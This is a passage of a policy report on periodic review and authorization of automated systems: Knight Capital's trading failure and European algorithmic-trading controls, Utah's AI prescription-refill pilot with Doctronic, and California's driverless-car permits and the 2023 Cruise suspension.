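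The certificate was also worded incorrectly. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule requires the chief executive to certify that the controls and procedures do comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake he had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar error, and all believed that Knight was in compliance. Better wording would not have saved Knight, because the signatures rested on the same incomplete review.

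Some of the SEC's criticisms do not depend on hindsight, although it wrote them after the failure, when the old code responsible was easy to identify. The rule itself requires controls against duplicate orders and against orders that exceed the firm's capital limits. A reviewer who had compared its text with Knight's systems could have found those gaps without imagining anything like Power Peg.

### What a better review would have examined

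According to the SEC, a simple second check of the installation could have averted the failure. Reading the error emails as part of monitoring could also have averted it, and a retest in 2005 could have exposed the fault in Power Peg. Other weaknesses had existed for months or years by the March certification, and a reviewer could have found them with fairly ordinary checks.

| Weakness at Knight in March 2012 | A check that could have exposed it |
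|---|---|
| Unused code remained on live servers | List the unused code and have engineers delete or retest it |
| The router had no adequate check on its own output | Make a test router send more orders than customers placed, and see what stops it |
| Position limits could not block orders | Exceed a limit in a test and see whether orders continue |
| Nobody had to double-check new router code | Trace a recent installation and find out who checked every server |
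| Staff had no guidance on disconnecting a faulty system | Hold a drill and time how long they take to shut the router down |

The consultant's remit covered most of this, including how Knight developed and installed software, its order routers, the link between capital limits and order entry, and its response to incidents. The consultant had to send the report to Knight and the SEC at the same time, and Knight had to give dates for carrying out the recommendations. If Knight thought a recommendation too burdensome, it could propose an alternative, which the consultant would assess. Knight's own yearly review had involved no outsider with this kind of influence.

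A review in March could not have found the missed server, because the mistake happened in late July. A rule like Europe's Article 11 would have required someone to review the new code before it was installed, but that person could have approved it without learning that one server had not received it. To find the mistake, someone had to compare all eight servers after the installation.

The European stress test would probably have helped only with Knight's monitoring tool, which fell behind under heavy trading and might have failed the test. The router might well have passed, because it processed an enormous number of orders without breaking down.

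Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute of erroneous trading. When losses can mount this quickly, even a well-monitored system needs a limit that acts automatically. A yearly reviewer can discover that a spending cap is not connected to the payment software, but only a connected cap can stop an agent during a bad run.

### What European supervisors have found since

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined the RTS 6 self-assessments and validation reports of ten firms that trade mainly with their own money for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). It found that the quality had improved since a 2018 review. Larger firms generally produced the most thorough assessments. Some firms had hired external auditors to check their assessments, which often led to further recommendations and a list of actions.

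The FCA also found failings that resemble Knight's. Some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, including outsourced IT and the training of compliance staff. Some firms had outdated policies or needed to fix known deficiencies more efficiently. At others, compliance staff did not know enough about the algorithms to challenge them. Some firms had not clearly documented what counted as a material change, while some of the better firms looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor.

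All ten firms nevertheless had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, so a poor self-assessment does not prove that a firm's trading is unsafe. The FCA mostly wrote of "some" firms without giving numbers, so it is hard to tell how common each failing was. Where it thought it appropriate, the FCA asked for attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm has made or will make the required improvements. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, reports that two firms had to provide them.

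ESMA began this work after the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, when share prices suddenly plunged. In 2024, ESMA and national regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls. Most firms had built them into their trading, but their practices often differed and were not always robust. ESMA's 2026 briefing therefore explains in some detail what a control has to do.

A "hard block" must stop any order that exceeds a limit, and traders must not be able to override it or avoid it by splitting the order. A "soft block" only warns them. ESMA wants limits on both parent and child orders, because many small orders can each look acceptable while their total is far too large. RTS 6 also requires limits on how often a strategy can execute, the kind of control that Knight's router needed. A reviewer of the invoice agent should likewise test the cap on its helpers' combined spending.

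### AI in the yearly review

ESMA's briefing discusses AI separately, unlike the FCA's findings, and acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses it. ESMA recommends covering AI through the existing yearly review. National regulators should check how a firm's self-assessment accounts for its use of AI, and the firm has to be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, although its list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

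ESMA is particularly concerned that an algorithm may recalibrate itself many times without any single adjustment counting as a material change, and that the firm may never test the combined result. For example, an algorithm that raises its typical order size by 1 percent each week will place orders 68 percent larger after a year. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous week's will find nothing unusual, so the yearly review has to compare the current version with the last tested version. ESMA also suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm whenever they extend it to a new market, retrain a machine-learning component, or replace an outside supplier or data feed.

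Firms that buy their AI from a vendor may find this difficult. ESMA holds a trading firm fully responsible for any algorithm it buys, and wants the firm to have access to test records and the power to suspend the algorithm without the vendor's consent. But the FCA found that some firms lacked a good technical understanding of how their third-party algorithms had been developed. A firm using a vendor's large AI model would probably know even less, since the vendor may not disclose how it trained the model. The firm could still test what the model does and limit its orders, but it would struggle to give regulators the explanation that ESMA expects.

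### Bank models

US banks also had a yearly review until April 2026. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on models such as those used to estimate whether a borrower will repay. Under the version published by the FDIC (2024), the federal deposit insurer, which adopted the guidance in 2017, banks should review each model at least once a year. The reviewer had to determine whether the model worked as intended and whether earlier validation was still sufficient, but could affirm the earlier work. Banks also had to track how often staff overrode a model, because frequent overrides often mean that it needs revision. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2, which sets no yearly minimum and lets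 the frequency of validation vary by model. The new guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing, so each bank has to decide how to control and review them. The OCC wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026), its bulletin announcing the change, that the agencies planned to request information soon about banks' use of AI, including agents.

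## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah: a twelve-month permission

In October 2025, Utah gave the company Doctronic twelve months' permission to renew patients' prescriptions with its AI system. The permission ends on a fixed date unless the state extends it, whereas a trading algorithm can keep running after its owner misses a yearly review. Utah's officials therefore had to decide, on a year's evidence, whether software should keep doing work that the law reserves for doctors and other licensed prescribers.

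The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The Office, Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing, which regulates the medical professions, signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, though its heading still includes the word "draft".

In the agreement, the licensing division promised not to enforce certain rules, including the ban on practising without a licence, as long as Doctronic kept to the terms. It did not license the software. It made a similar promise to doctors whose names appear on the AI's prescriptions but who do not deal with the patients. Injured patients can still sue. Utah could not waive federal law, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI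 ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### How the system handles a request

A patient opens an account on Doctronic's website and proves their identity through an outside service. They then photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name and reads the drug and dose. It also checks Surescripts, a network that records which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the software hands the case to a provider licensed in Utah.

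Next the software asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software sends the pharmacy a refill for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must escalate a case that is complex, contains conflicting information or raises a safety concern. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a refill came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic doctor. The software may not start a new drug or change a dose, and a patient can have only a limited number of refills before seeing a clinician.

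The agreement's list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, including vitamins, contraceptives, antidepressants, and common treatments for high blood pressure and diabetes. Some entries carry more risk, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the steroid prednisone, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. The list excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review, January 2026) reported that the pilot also excluded pain management drugs, but the signed list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and several other painkillers.

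### Three phases and no pass mark

Doctors check less of the software's work as the pilot goes on. Under the signed agreement, a licensed doctor reviews every refill for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends refills directly to the pharmacy, and doctors review all of them afterwards. After that, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of refills each month, analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

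Doctronic must measure several things in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the software and, from the second phase, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor. The agreement calls these measures "benchmarks" but sets no numerical threshold for any of them. If doctors agreed with the software 85 or 95 percent of the time, a reviewer could not tell from the agreement whether that was good enough.

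Becker's reported the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the agreement sets it at 250 patients in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed the rule to something closer to Becker's version. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now becomes eligible to move on separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the office must still approve the move.

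This tightens the requirement considerably. The drug list has nine classes. If the office uses those classes as its groups, which the FAQ does not specify, doctors will have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can reach the second phase. Separate counts also prevent a good record with vitamins and blood-pressure pills from qualifying blood thinners for that phase. But a group could reach 250 prescriptions with poor results, so the office's approval matters more than the number.

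### Reports and grounds for ending the pilot

Every month, Doctronic must tell the office how many requests the software accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor and the software agreed. It must also send a random sample of cases without patients' names, and report complaints and any harm it learns of. Doctronic may not learn of some harm, because a patient who has a bad reaction may go to a hospital that has never heard of the company and so wouldn't notify it.

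Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and a change in the law can also end it. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office can ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement becomes void and the licensing division can enforce the usual rules again.

The office can end the pilot without giving a reason, so it doesn't have to prove a breach before it acts. However, the agreement lists no event that would automatically stop autonomous refills or bring back full review by doctors, so somebody has to notice a problem and decide to act. For its newer pilots in which AI starts a treatment, the office requires companies to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, which immediately pauses autonomous operation and returns every case to a doctor. Doctronic's agreement would be safer with a similar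 automatic downgrade.

### How an extension works

When the parties signed, Utah law limited a first agreement to twelve months, according to FindLaw's copy of *Utah Code Title 13. Commerce and Trade § 13-72-305. Program extension*. A company could request one twelve-month extension at least 30 days before its agreement ended, and the office had to answer before the term expired. Doctronic's agreement repeats these rules.

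A state regulation, *Utah Admin. Code R166-72-7* (2024), lists what the office may consider when it decides:

- whether the company's participation has benefited the state's "learning laboratory", the program under which it grants these permissions
- what more the state could learn
- any proposed or imminent law on AI
- any other relevant factor

The regulation does not list safety among the factors for granting an extension. The office can consider safety under the last factor, and it can refuse an extension for any lawful reason, so it does not have to extend a dangerous pilot. But the listed factors favour pilots from which the state can still learn. A company that had moved slowly and produced little evidence could correctly argue that the state had plenty left to learn. This approach makes sense for an experiment, but using it to decide whether a system should keep its authority comes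 close to rewarding a lack of results.

Another problem is that the office had to decide on an extension before Doctronic's final report was due. Doctronic's term ran to about 24 October 2026, so the company had to request an extension by about 24 September and the office had to decide within the following month. The final report, which must cover harm to patients, lawsuits and complaints, is due up to 30 days after the agreement ends, and it is the only document that would describe the whole term. A state that wanted to use that report when deciding would have to make it due before the extension request.

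The Utah Legislature has since made longer pilots possible. Its *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) renumbered the extension section, effective 6 May 2026, and according to the office's FAQ, it can now grant two twelve-month extensions. This explains why the office's director, Zach Boyd, gave the length of these arrangements as one to three years, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctronic's signed agreement still allows only one extension, although the parties can amend it in writing.

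Under the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 332* (2025), the whole chapter of law that contains the program also expires, on 1 July 2027, and the 2026 amendments kept that date for the extension section. A full-year extension for Doctronic would run until October 2027, so unless legislators renewed the law first, the extension would outlast it by nearly four months.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended a refill in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the refill recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They considered 69 percent of the escalations appropriate and 31 percent overly cautious.

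The pilot was still in its first phase, so a doctor saw every case before any drug went out. Applied to 1,000 requests, a round number chosen for illustration, the percentages give these results:

| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended a refill (720) | 655 | 65, wanting more information |
| Software escalated the case (280) | 193 | 87, finding it overly cautious |

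The doctors saw a reason to hold up 258 requests. The software had flagged 193 of them and would have sent the other 65, about a quarter, straight to the pharmacy. The office has described the system as overcautious and welcomed that. The description is partly right, since the software escalated 87 cases without good reason, but those escalations do nothing for the patients whose requests it missed.

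A missed pause is not always dangerous, because the recent blood test a doctor asks for may turn out to be normal. By about three months into the pilot, Doctronic had rated the reported disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale of medical risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page on the pilot's progress. The office added that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then.

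The reviewing doctors and whoever graded the disagreements worked for Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare mentions this as a limit on the results, along with the small sample, in which chance could move the percentages by several points. The doctors may well have judged honestly, but they were deciding whether their employer's product was ready to work without them, and they mostly judged it on information the product had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor reading its notes might not have known to ask either.

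*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for its medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. It would therefore be unfair to count every disagreement as the software's mistake. But similar agreement rates can hide different kinds of error, because the rate counts every disagreement the same. Two doctors might disagree about whether a blood test from eight months ago is recent enough, while the software might overlook that a patient is pregnant.

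The office began an independent evaluation, and the slides list outside validation of the reported data as one of the improvements to the pilot. No findings from that evaluation are known. An outside team tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate attacks by users. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances.

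These results are still better evidence than Utah had when it signed. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 cases in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 percent of the time. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study, and the cases came from urgent care, where patients arrive with a new complaint. Refilling a drug that someone has taken for years raises different questions, such as whether the dose is still right for their kidney function.

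The office had much less to report about benefits. It had agreed with Doctronic to collect safety data first and to look later at costs and patients' health, including effects on different groups of patients. About three months in, it had only anecdotes about round-the-clock access, service in several languages and convenience for pharmacists. Checking safety first is sensible, but an official asked to extend the pilot might know how often doctors agreed with the AI without knowing whether patients were better off.

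### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office and recommended suspending the program immediately until the two sides had discussed it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also rejected the agreement's premise that a refill is routine. They argued that each refill requires someone to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and check for side effects and interactions, and that patients who go without this can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

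The next day, the AI office and the licensing division refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the software asks the kinds of questions the board had in mind. Their main reason for refusing was that a licensed doctor was still approving every refill, which in their view already kept the pilot at the normal standard of care. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and offered to review the pilot's data with it.

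Much of this dispute is about what the AI should be compared with. The board described how a doctor should handle a refill, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), issued two weeks later, described what doctors often do in practice. In many practices, a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with limited attention to each patient. In an emergency, Utah also lets a pharmacist supply some drugs without the prescriber's approval, up to 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed. Software that asks every patient the same careful questions might be an improvement, but the office acknowledges that it has no precise national data on how closely doctors look at each refill, so the size of any improvement is a guess.

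The memorandum's main subject was whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not whether a patient's kidneys are failing or a specialist told them to stop a drug last week. The office conceded that such gaps matter most in the care of long-term illness, which the pilot covers. It considered requiring either the record or a free video appointment, encouraging them, or leaving the pilot unchanged. It recommended encouraging them and having Doctronic record why patients declined both.

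It argued that a strict requirement would shut out some of the people the pilot might help most. By one estimate, 22.1 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But the free appointment would have solved this problem for anyone willing to take it, and a patient who will not speak to a doctor even once is a doubtful candidate for refills without a doctor's involvement.

Two of the office's other arguments are weaker. It said the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but in the same memorandum it called for up-to-date laboratory results before the system could refill blood thinners, and for a blood test with chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure. It also argued that doctors were reviewing every refill, as it had two weeks earlier when it refused to suspend the pilot. That review may have justified both decisions at the time, but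 the pilot is meant to test whether doctors can stop reviewing every refill. Once they stop, the office will need other grounds for both decisions.

### What the state changed

The dispute led to new controls. The memorandum proposed removing flecainide and, for the same reason, other drugs for irregular heartbeats. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, it proposed that the software ask about bleeding, stroke-like symptoms, interacting drugs and planned surgery before every refill, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any question. Patients on these drugs would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days and twice a year after that. Patients on long-term prednisone would have to see one after 60 days and then every quarter.

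The board had asked for a suspension, but the office instead narrowed the program's scope and supervised it more closely. By late October, the office had removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, from the program. Its FAQ does not mention the new screening questions or the required visits, so it is unclear how many of them took effect.

The memorandum also dealt with liability. Doctronic's terms of service claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for claims about refills. Companies in the program must now carry insurance or set aside their own funds for such claims, and the office forbids broad disclaimers of liability.

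According to the FAQ, the licensing standards for the responsible doctors are unchanged. In the signed agreement, however, the licensing division promised not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who serves only as the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. Such a doctor could still be sued but would have less reason to fear for their licence, which makes having a named prescriber a weaker safeguard.

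### Gradual widening

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, criticized the arrangement in a March 2026 *JAMA Health Forum* commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. She found it unclear how far Doctronic would be accountable for prescribing errors. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a system after a customer has accepted it, and nobody examines the changes as closely as the original. The state lists Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

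The agreement lets the office's director amend Doctronic's proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division, without a new agreement. Doctronic also promised to keep improving the system, partly by feeding clinical outcomes back into its training. The agreement doesn't require the company to repeat the first 250 cases after it changes the model. A group of drugs could therefore qualify for the second phase based on one version's record but enter that phase with a different version. Europe's rules for trading algorithms require someone to review a material change before it goes live, and a similar clause would suit Doctronic's agreement.

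So far, the state's known changes to the Doctronic pilot have narrowed it, but the wider program has grown quickly. In its slides, the state asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. Legion Health received permission to refill psychiatric drugs. On 5 October 2026 the AI office announced three more pilots, described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will refill existing prescriptions for stable adults. Expect Fitness will assign diagnosis codes and draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists will check the plans at first. Nolla Health's software will diagnose mild to moderate acne and write new prescriptions for it, which Doctronic's software is not allowed to do.

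Some newer agreements are stricter. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* gives the pass marks in Legion's agreement, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes the stages in Nolla's.

| | Doctronic, as signed | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Refills from a list of 192 drugs | Refills of psychiatric drugs | New prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels |
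| Doctors review before sending | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Later checks | 5 to 10% a month | Samples, and audits after incidents | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure | Over 98%, then 99% | At least 95% |

The figure for Nolla comes from the office's FAQ, which applies it to pilots that start new treatments. Doctronic's 91 percent agreement rate on recommended refills would probably have missed both standards, although the agreements may define that rate differently.

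The number of checks does not rise steadily with risk across the three pilots. Nolla's software makes the most consequential kind of decision, starting a treatment, but has the fewest cases under full review. This is partly because an acne cream usually does little worse than irritate the skin. The medical board also had more say this time. Nolla met the board before receiving approval, and a doctor the board chose will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions. This oversight answers the most obvious criticism of Doctronic's results, that the company's own doctors produced them.

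### October 2026

Doctronic's first term ended around 24 October 2026. No public record of an extension or a refusal has been found. On that date, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ listed the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026 and described any continuation as a decision for the office, not an automatic renewal. On 1 December, the office's home page mentioned no decision. The office must report to the Legislature before 30 November each year on the agreements in place, so its 2026 report should show whether Doctronic's was still in place.

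The pilot's current phase is also uncertain. In July 2026, doctors were still checking every decision, and Doctronic hoped to move soon to fully automatic refills, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian summary of the Associated Press report. There is no known announcement since then that any group of drugs has entered the second phase. Because the groups now advance separately, the pilot could be in two phases at once.

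If every group was still in the first phase in October, the office had no record of the software working without a doctor reviewing renewals before they reached the pharmacy. The twelve-month term also started before the software launched. It began when the last party signed in October 2025, but Becker's dates the launch to December and TechTarget to January, so the office could have had at most nine or ten months of evidence.

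That evidence could support an extension that kept doctors checking every refill, but it gives much less support to one that let the second phase begin. A decision recorded only as "extended" would not show which of the two was granted. Refusing an extension would also have been relatively easy at that stage. Doctors were already approving each refill, so they could have taken over the work with less disruption than after a year in which patients and pharmacies had come to rely on the software alone.

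## Driverless cars in California: permits, fleet cuts and suspension

Utah narrowed Doctronic's pilot by taking two drugs off its list. California can similarly narrow a driverless fleet's permission by keeping the cars off certain roads or limiting their number. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gained explicit powers to do this in April 2026. Before that, in 2023, it had to ask the robotaxi company Cruise to halve its fleet, and about two months later it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In November 2026 it banned the driverless cars of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from every freeway in the state.

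### The permit ladder

A company first tests its cars with a trained driver behind the wheel. After at least 50,000 miles, it can apply to test them without a driver. After another 50,000 driverless miles, it can apply to deploy them, for instance as taxis. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. The miles have to cover the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, hours and other conditions in which its maker designed it to drive itself.

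The terms are in two sets of California DMV rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| DMV permit | Term | What the company must do to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Two years | Apply at least 60 days before expiry, submit a safety case and pay $3,600 |
| Testing without a driver | Two years | The same, and also hold a valid permit for testing with a driver |
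| Deployment | No end date | Follow the rules and get approval before widening the scope |

A company must stop testing when its permit expires unless the DMV has renewed it. To renew, the company must describe its safety case again, and the DMV can ask outside experts to help review it. A first application for driverless testing must also include a year's record of collisions, system failures and hard braking, but a renewal does not require this record. The DMV therefore has to rely on the company's monthly reports for most of the evidence about the expiring term.

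The deployment permit is the only one with no renewal date, although it lets a company run a commercial fleet without drivers. The permit for testing cars with a trained driver ready to take over must be renewed every two years. The DMV can act against a deployed fleet at any time, and a fixed expiry date may discourage a company from investing in its service. But, as with ongoing authorization in US agencies, no official ever has to decide that the fleet should continue.

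Companies need new approval to add a type of road or a new area, change their operating hours, raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, drop a restriction or use a different vehicle model. For a car, approval requires at least 25,000 more test miles and an updated safety case. New driving software is not on the list, so a company can replace that software without new approval, provided the cars keep to the same conditions.

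When the DMV approves a wider scope for a driverless testing permit, the permit's two-year term also restarts. A company that expanded its testing every eighteen months would never reach a renewal date, though the DMV would see a new safety case each time.

Carrying passengers requires separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses limousine and ride-hailing companies. The commission's framework, built in 2018 and 2020, has a pilot program with free rides and a deployment program in which companies can charge. Each program has one permit for cars with a safety driver and another for cars without one. A company must hold the matching DMV permit, report on its trips every quarter, and hold an ordinary carrier permit, which state law limits to three years. The commission opened a review of this framework in August 2025.

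The DMV and the commission decide separately. In November 2025 the DMV greatly enlarged the area where Waymo could operate, but Waymo still needed the commission's approval to carry passengers in San Diego, as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reported.

### What the disengagement reports measured

For years, the best-known figures on self-driving cars in California came from yearly disengagement reports, in which companies with testing permits counted how often a car left self-driving mode because the technology failed or the driver had to take over for safety. The California DMV announced the reports for December 2024 to November 2025 in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in that period.

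Miles driven per disengagement, which journalists often used to rank companies, was a poor guide to safety. A company testing on quiet suburban streets might record one disengagement every 20,000 miles, while a better system in central San Francisco might record one every 2,000. A cautious test driver who took over early also gave the company a worse score than one who waited to see whether the car would cope.

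Companies also had some discretion over what to count. After a driver took over, engineers could simulate what the car would have done next and leave the event out if the simulation ended harmlessly. The new rules require companies to report system failures regardless of the simulation's result.

The reports also gave little information about cars without drivers. According to a California State Assembly committee, nearly half of the 9 million test miles were driverless, so no driver was in the seat to take over. The reports excluded commercial rides entirely. The committee put Waymo's total driving since 2023 at 61.5 million miles, so the best-known safety figures omitted most of the driving that mattered to the public.

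### What companies report now

The 2026 rules replace disengagements with several narrower measures and require most reports more often.

| Event or figure | During testing | In commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | By federal deadlines | By federal deadlines |
| Miles in self-driving mode | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Immobilizations | Monthly, for driverless cars | Quarterly, for cars that need no driver |
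| System failures that made a person take over | Monthly, for cars with a test driver | Quarterly, for cars that need a person ready to drive |
| Hard braking | Monthly | No regular report |
| Police notices of traffic violations | Within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | Within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent |

An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. The company must report how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether it stopped on railway tracks. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), at a rate above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

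These definitions leave companies less room for judgement, and the mileage reports let the DMV calculate rates. The police notices, which began in July 2026, also give the DMV evidence from outside the company. An officer who sees a violation without stopping the car must send a copy of the notice to both the DMV and the company.

System failures remain harder to define. The rules describe them as malfunctions that keep the car from driving reliably. It is unclear whether a company has to report a test driver taking over when the software is working normally but has chosen a dangerous path.

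The lack of regular hard-braking reports from commercial fleets is a larger gap, because sudden braking can reveal near misses and Waymo does most of its driving in commercial service. Also, if a driverless taxi drove through a closed construction zone without hitting anything or getting stuck, the DMV's routine reports would record it only if a police officer saw it and wrote a notice.

Several of the monthly reports became compulsory only 120 days after the rules took effect, so nobody will have a full year of the new data before the second half of 2027.

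### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 10 August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. A week later, a Cruise taxi carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine that was on its way to an emergency.

On 18 August the DMV, which was investigating several incidents, asked Cruise to halve its active fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed. The DMV had to ask because the deployment rules of the time let it suspend or revoke a permit but not restrict one. A smaller fleet has fewer chances to cause an accident, but each remaining car runs the same software and will make the same mistakes.

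On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played a video from the taxi. According to the DMV, the video ended when the taxi first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the taxi had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full recording and received it on 13 October.

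Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm reported in January 2024 that Cruise had meant to play the whole recording but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. According to the firm, staff who knew about the dragging had relied on the video to show it and did not describe it aloud. The firm did not find that Cruise's leaders had intended to deceive the regulators, but it blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards them. Because Cruise was paying for the investigation, the finding on intent calls for more caution than the criticism of Cruise.

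On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. It considered the cars unsafe for public operation and concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Under the rules then in force, either reason was enough for an immediate suspension. The Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's driverless passenger service on the same day.

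The DMV stopped Cruise's taxi service but let the company keep its permit to test with a driver. Cruise could therefore still gather evidence for a return, though any further testing had to be at a lower level of autonomy.

### Conditions for return and penalties

The suspension had no end date. Under the old rules, the DMV had to verify that Cruise had corrected the deficiencies and then lift the suspension before Cruise could redeploy its cars. The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps to complete before it could apply to have the suspension lifted.

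Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responds after a collision, and its chief executive resigned in November. Cruise later resumed driving in other cities with people at the wheel, but it never regained its driverless permits in California. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The penalties arrived while Cruise was still trying to recover:

- In June 2024 the Public Utilities Commission approved a settlement of $112,500 over Cruise's incomplete account.
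- In September the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's crash reports had left out the dragging.
- In November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine in return for a deferred prosecution.

The fines add up to about $2.1 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so losing the permits threatened the business far more than the fines did.

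### Control of the recording

The decisive evidence was the car's own recording, which showed that the taxi had stopped and then moved again with the woman underneath. Another driver had started the accident, but the second movement was a serious failure of Cruise's software. The DMV had no copy of the recording and could not retrieve one itself, so it relied on Cruise to choose, play and send the video. It knew to ask for the rest of the video only because another agency had told it about the dragging.

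The 2026 rules strengthen the DMV's power to investigate incidents and act against permits. It can demand video, sensor data and a full description of an incident, and it can suspend or restrict a deployment permit if the company fails to respond or supplies misleading information in any submission. It can also begin an inquiry based on a credible report from the public or material posted online, without waiting for the company to disclose a problem.

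However, the rules on stored recordings would not have solved the problem in the Cruise case, because the dragging happened after the first impact. Each car must save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format, and the company must keep the data for three years. The DMV can ask for later footage, but the car is not required to have saved any. The revision also dropped a requirement that the recorder be readable with a commercially available tool, which would have made it easier for outsiders to extract the data without the company's help.

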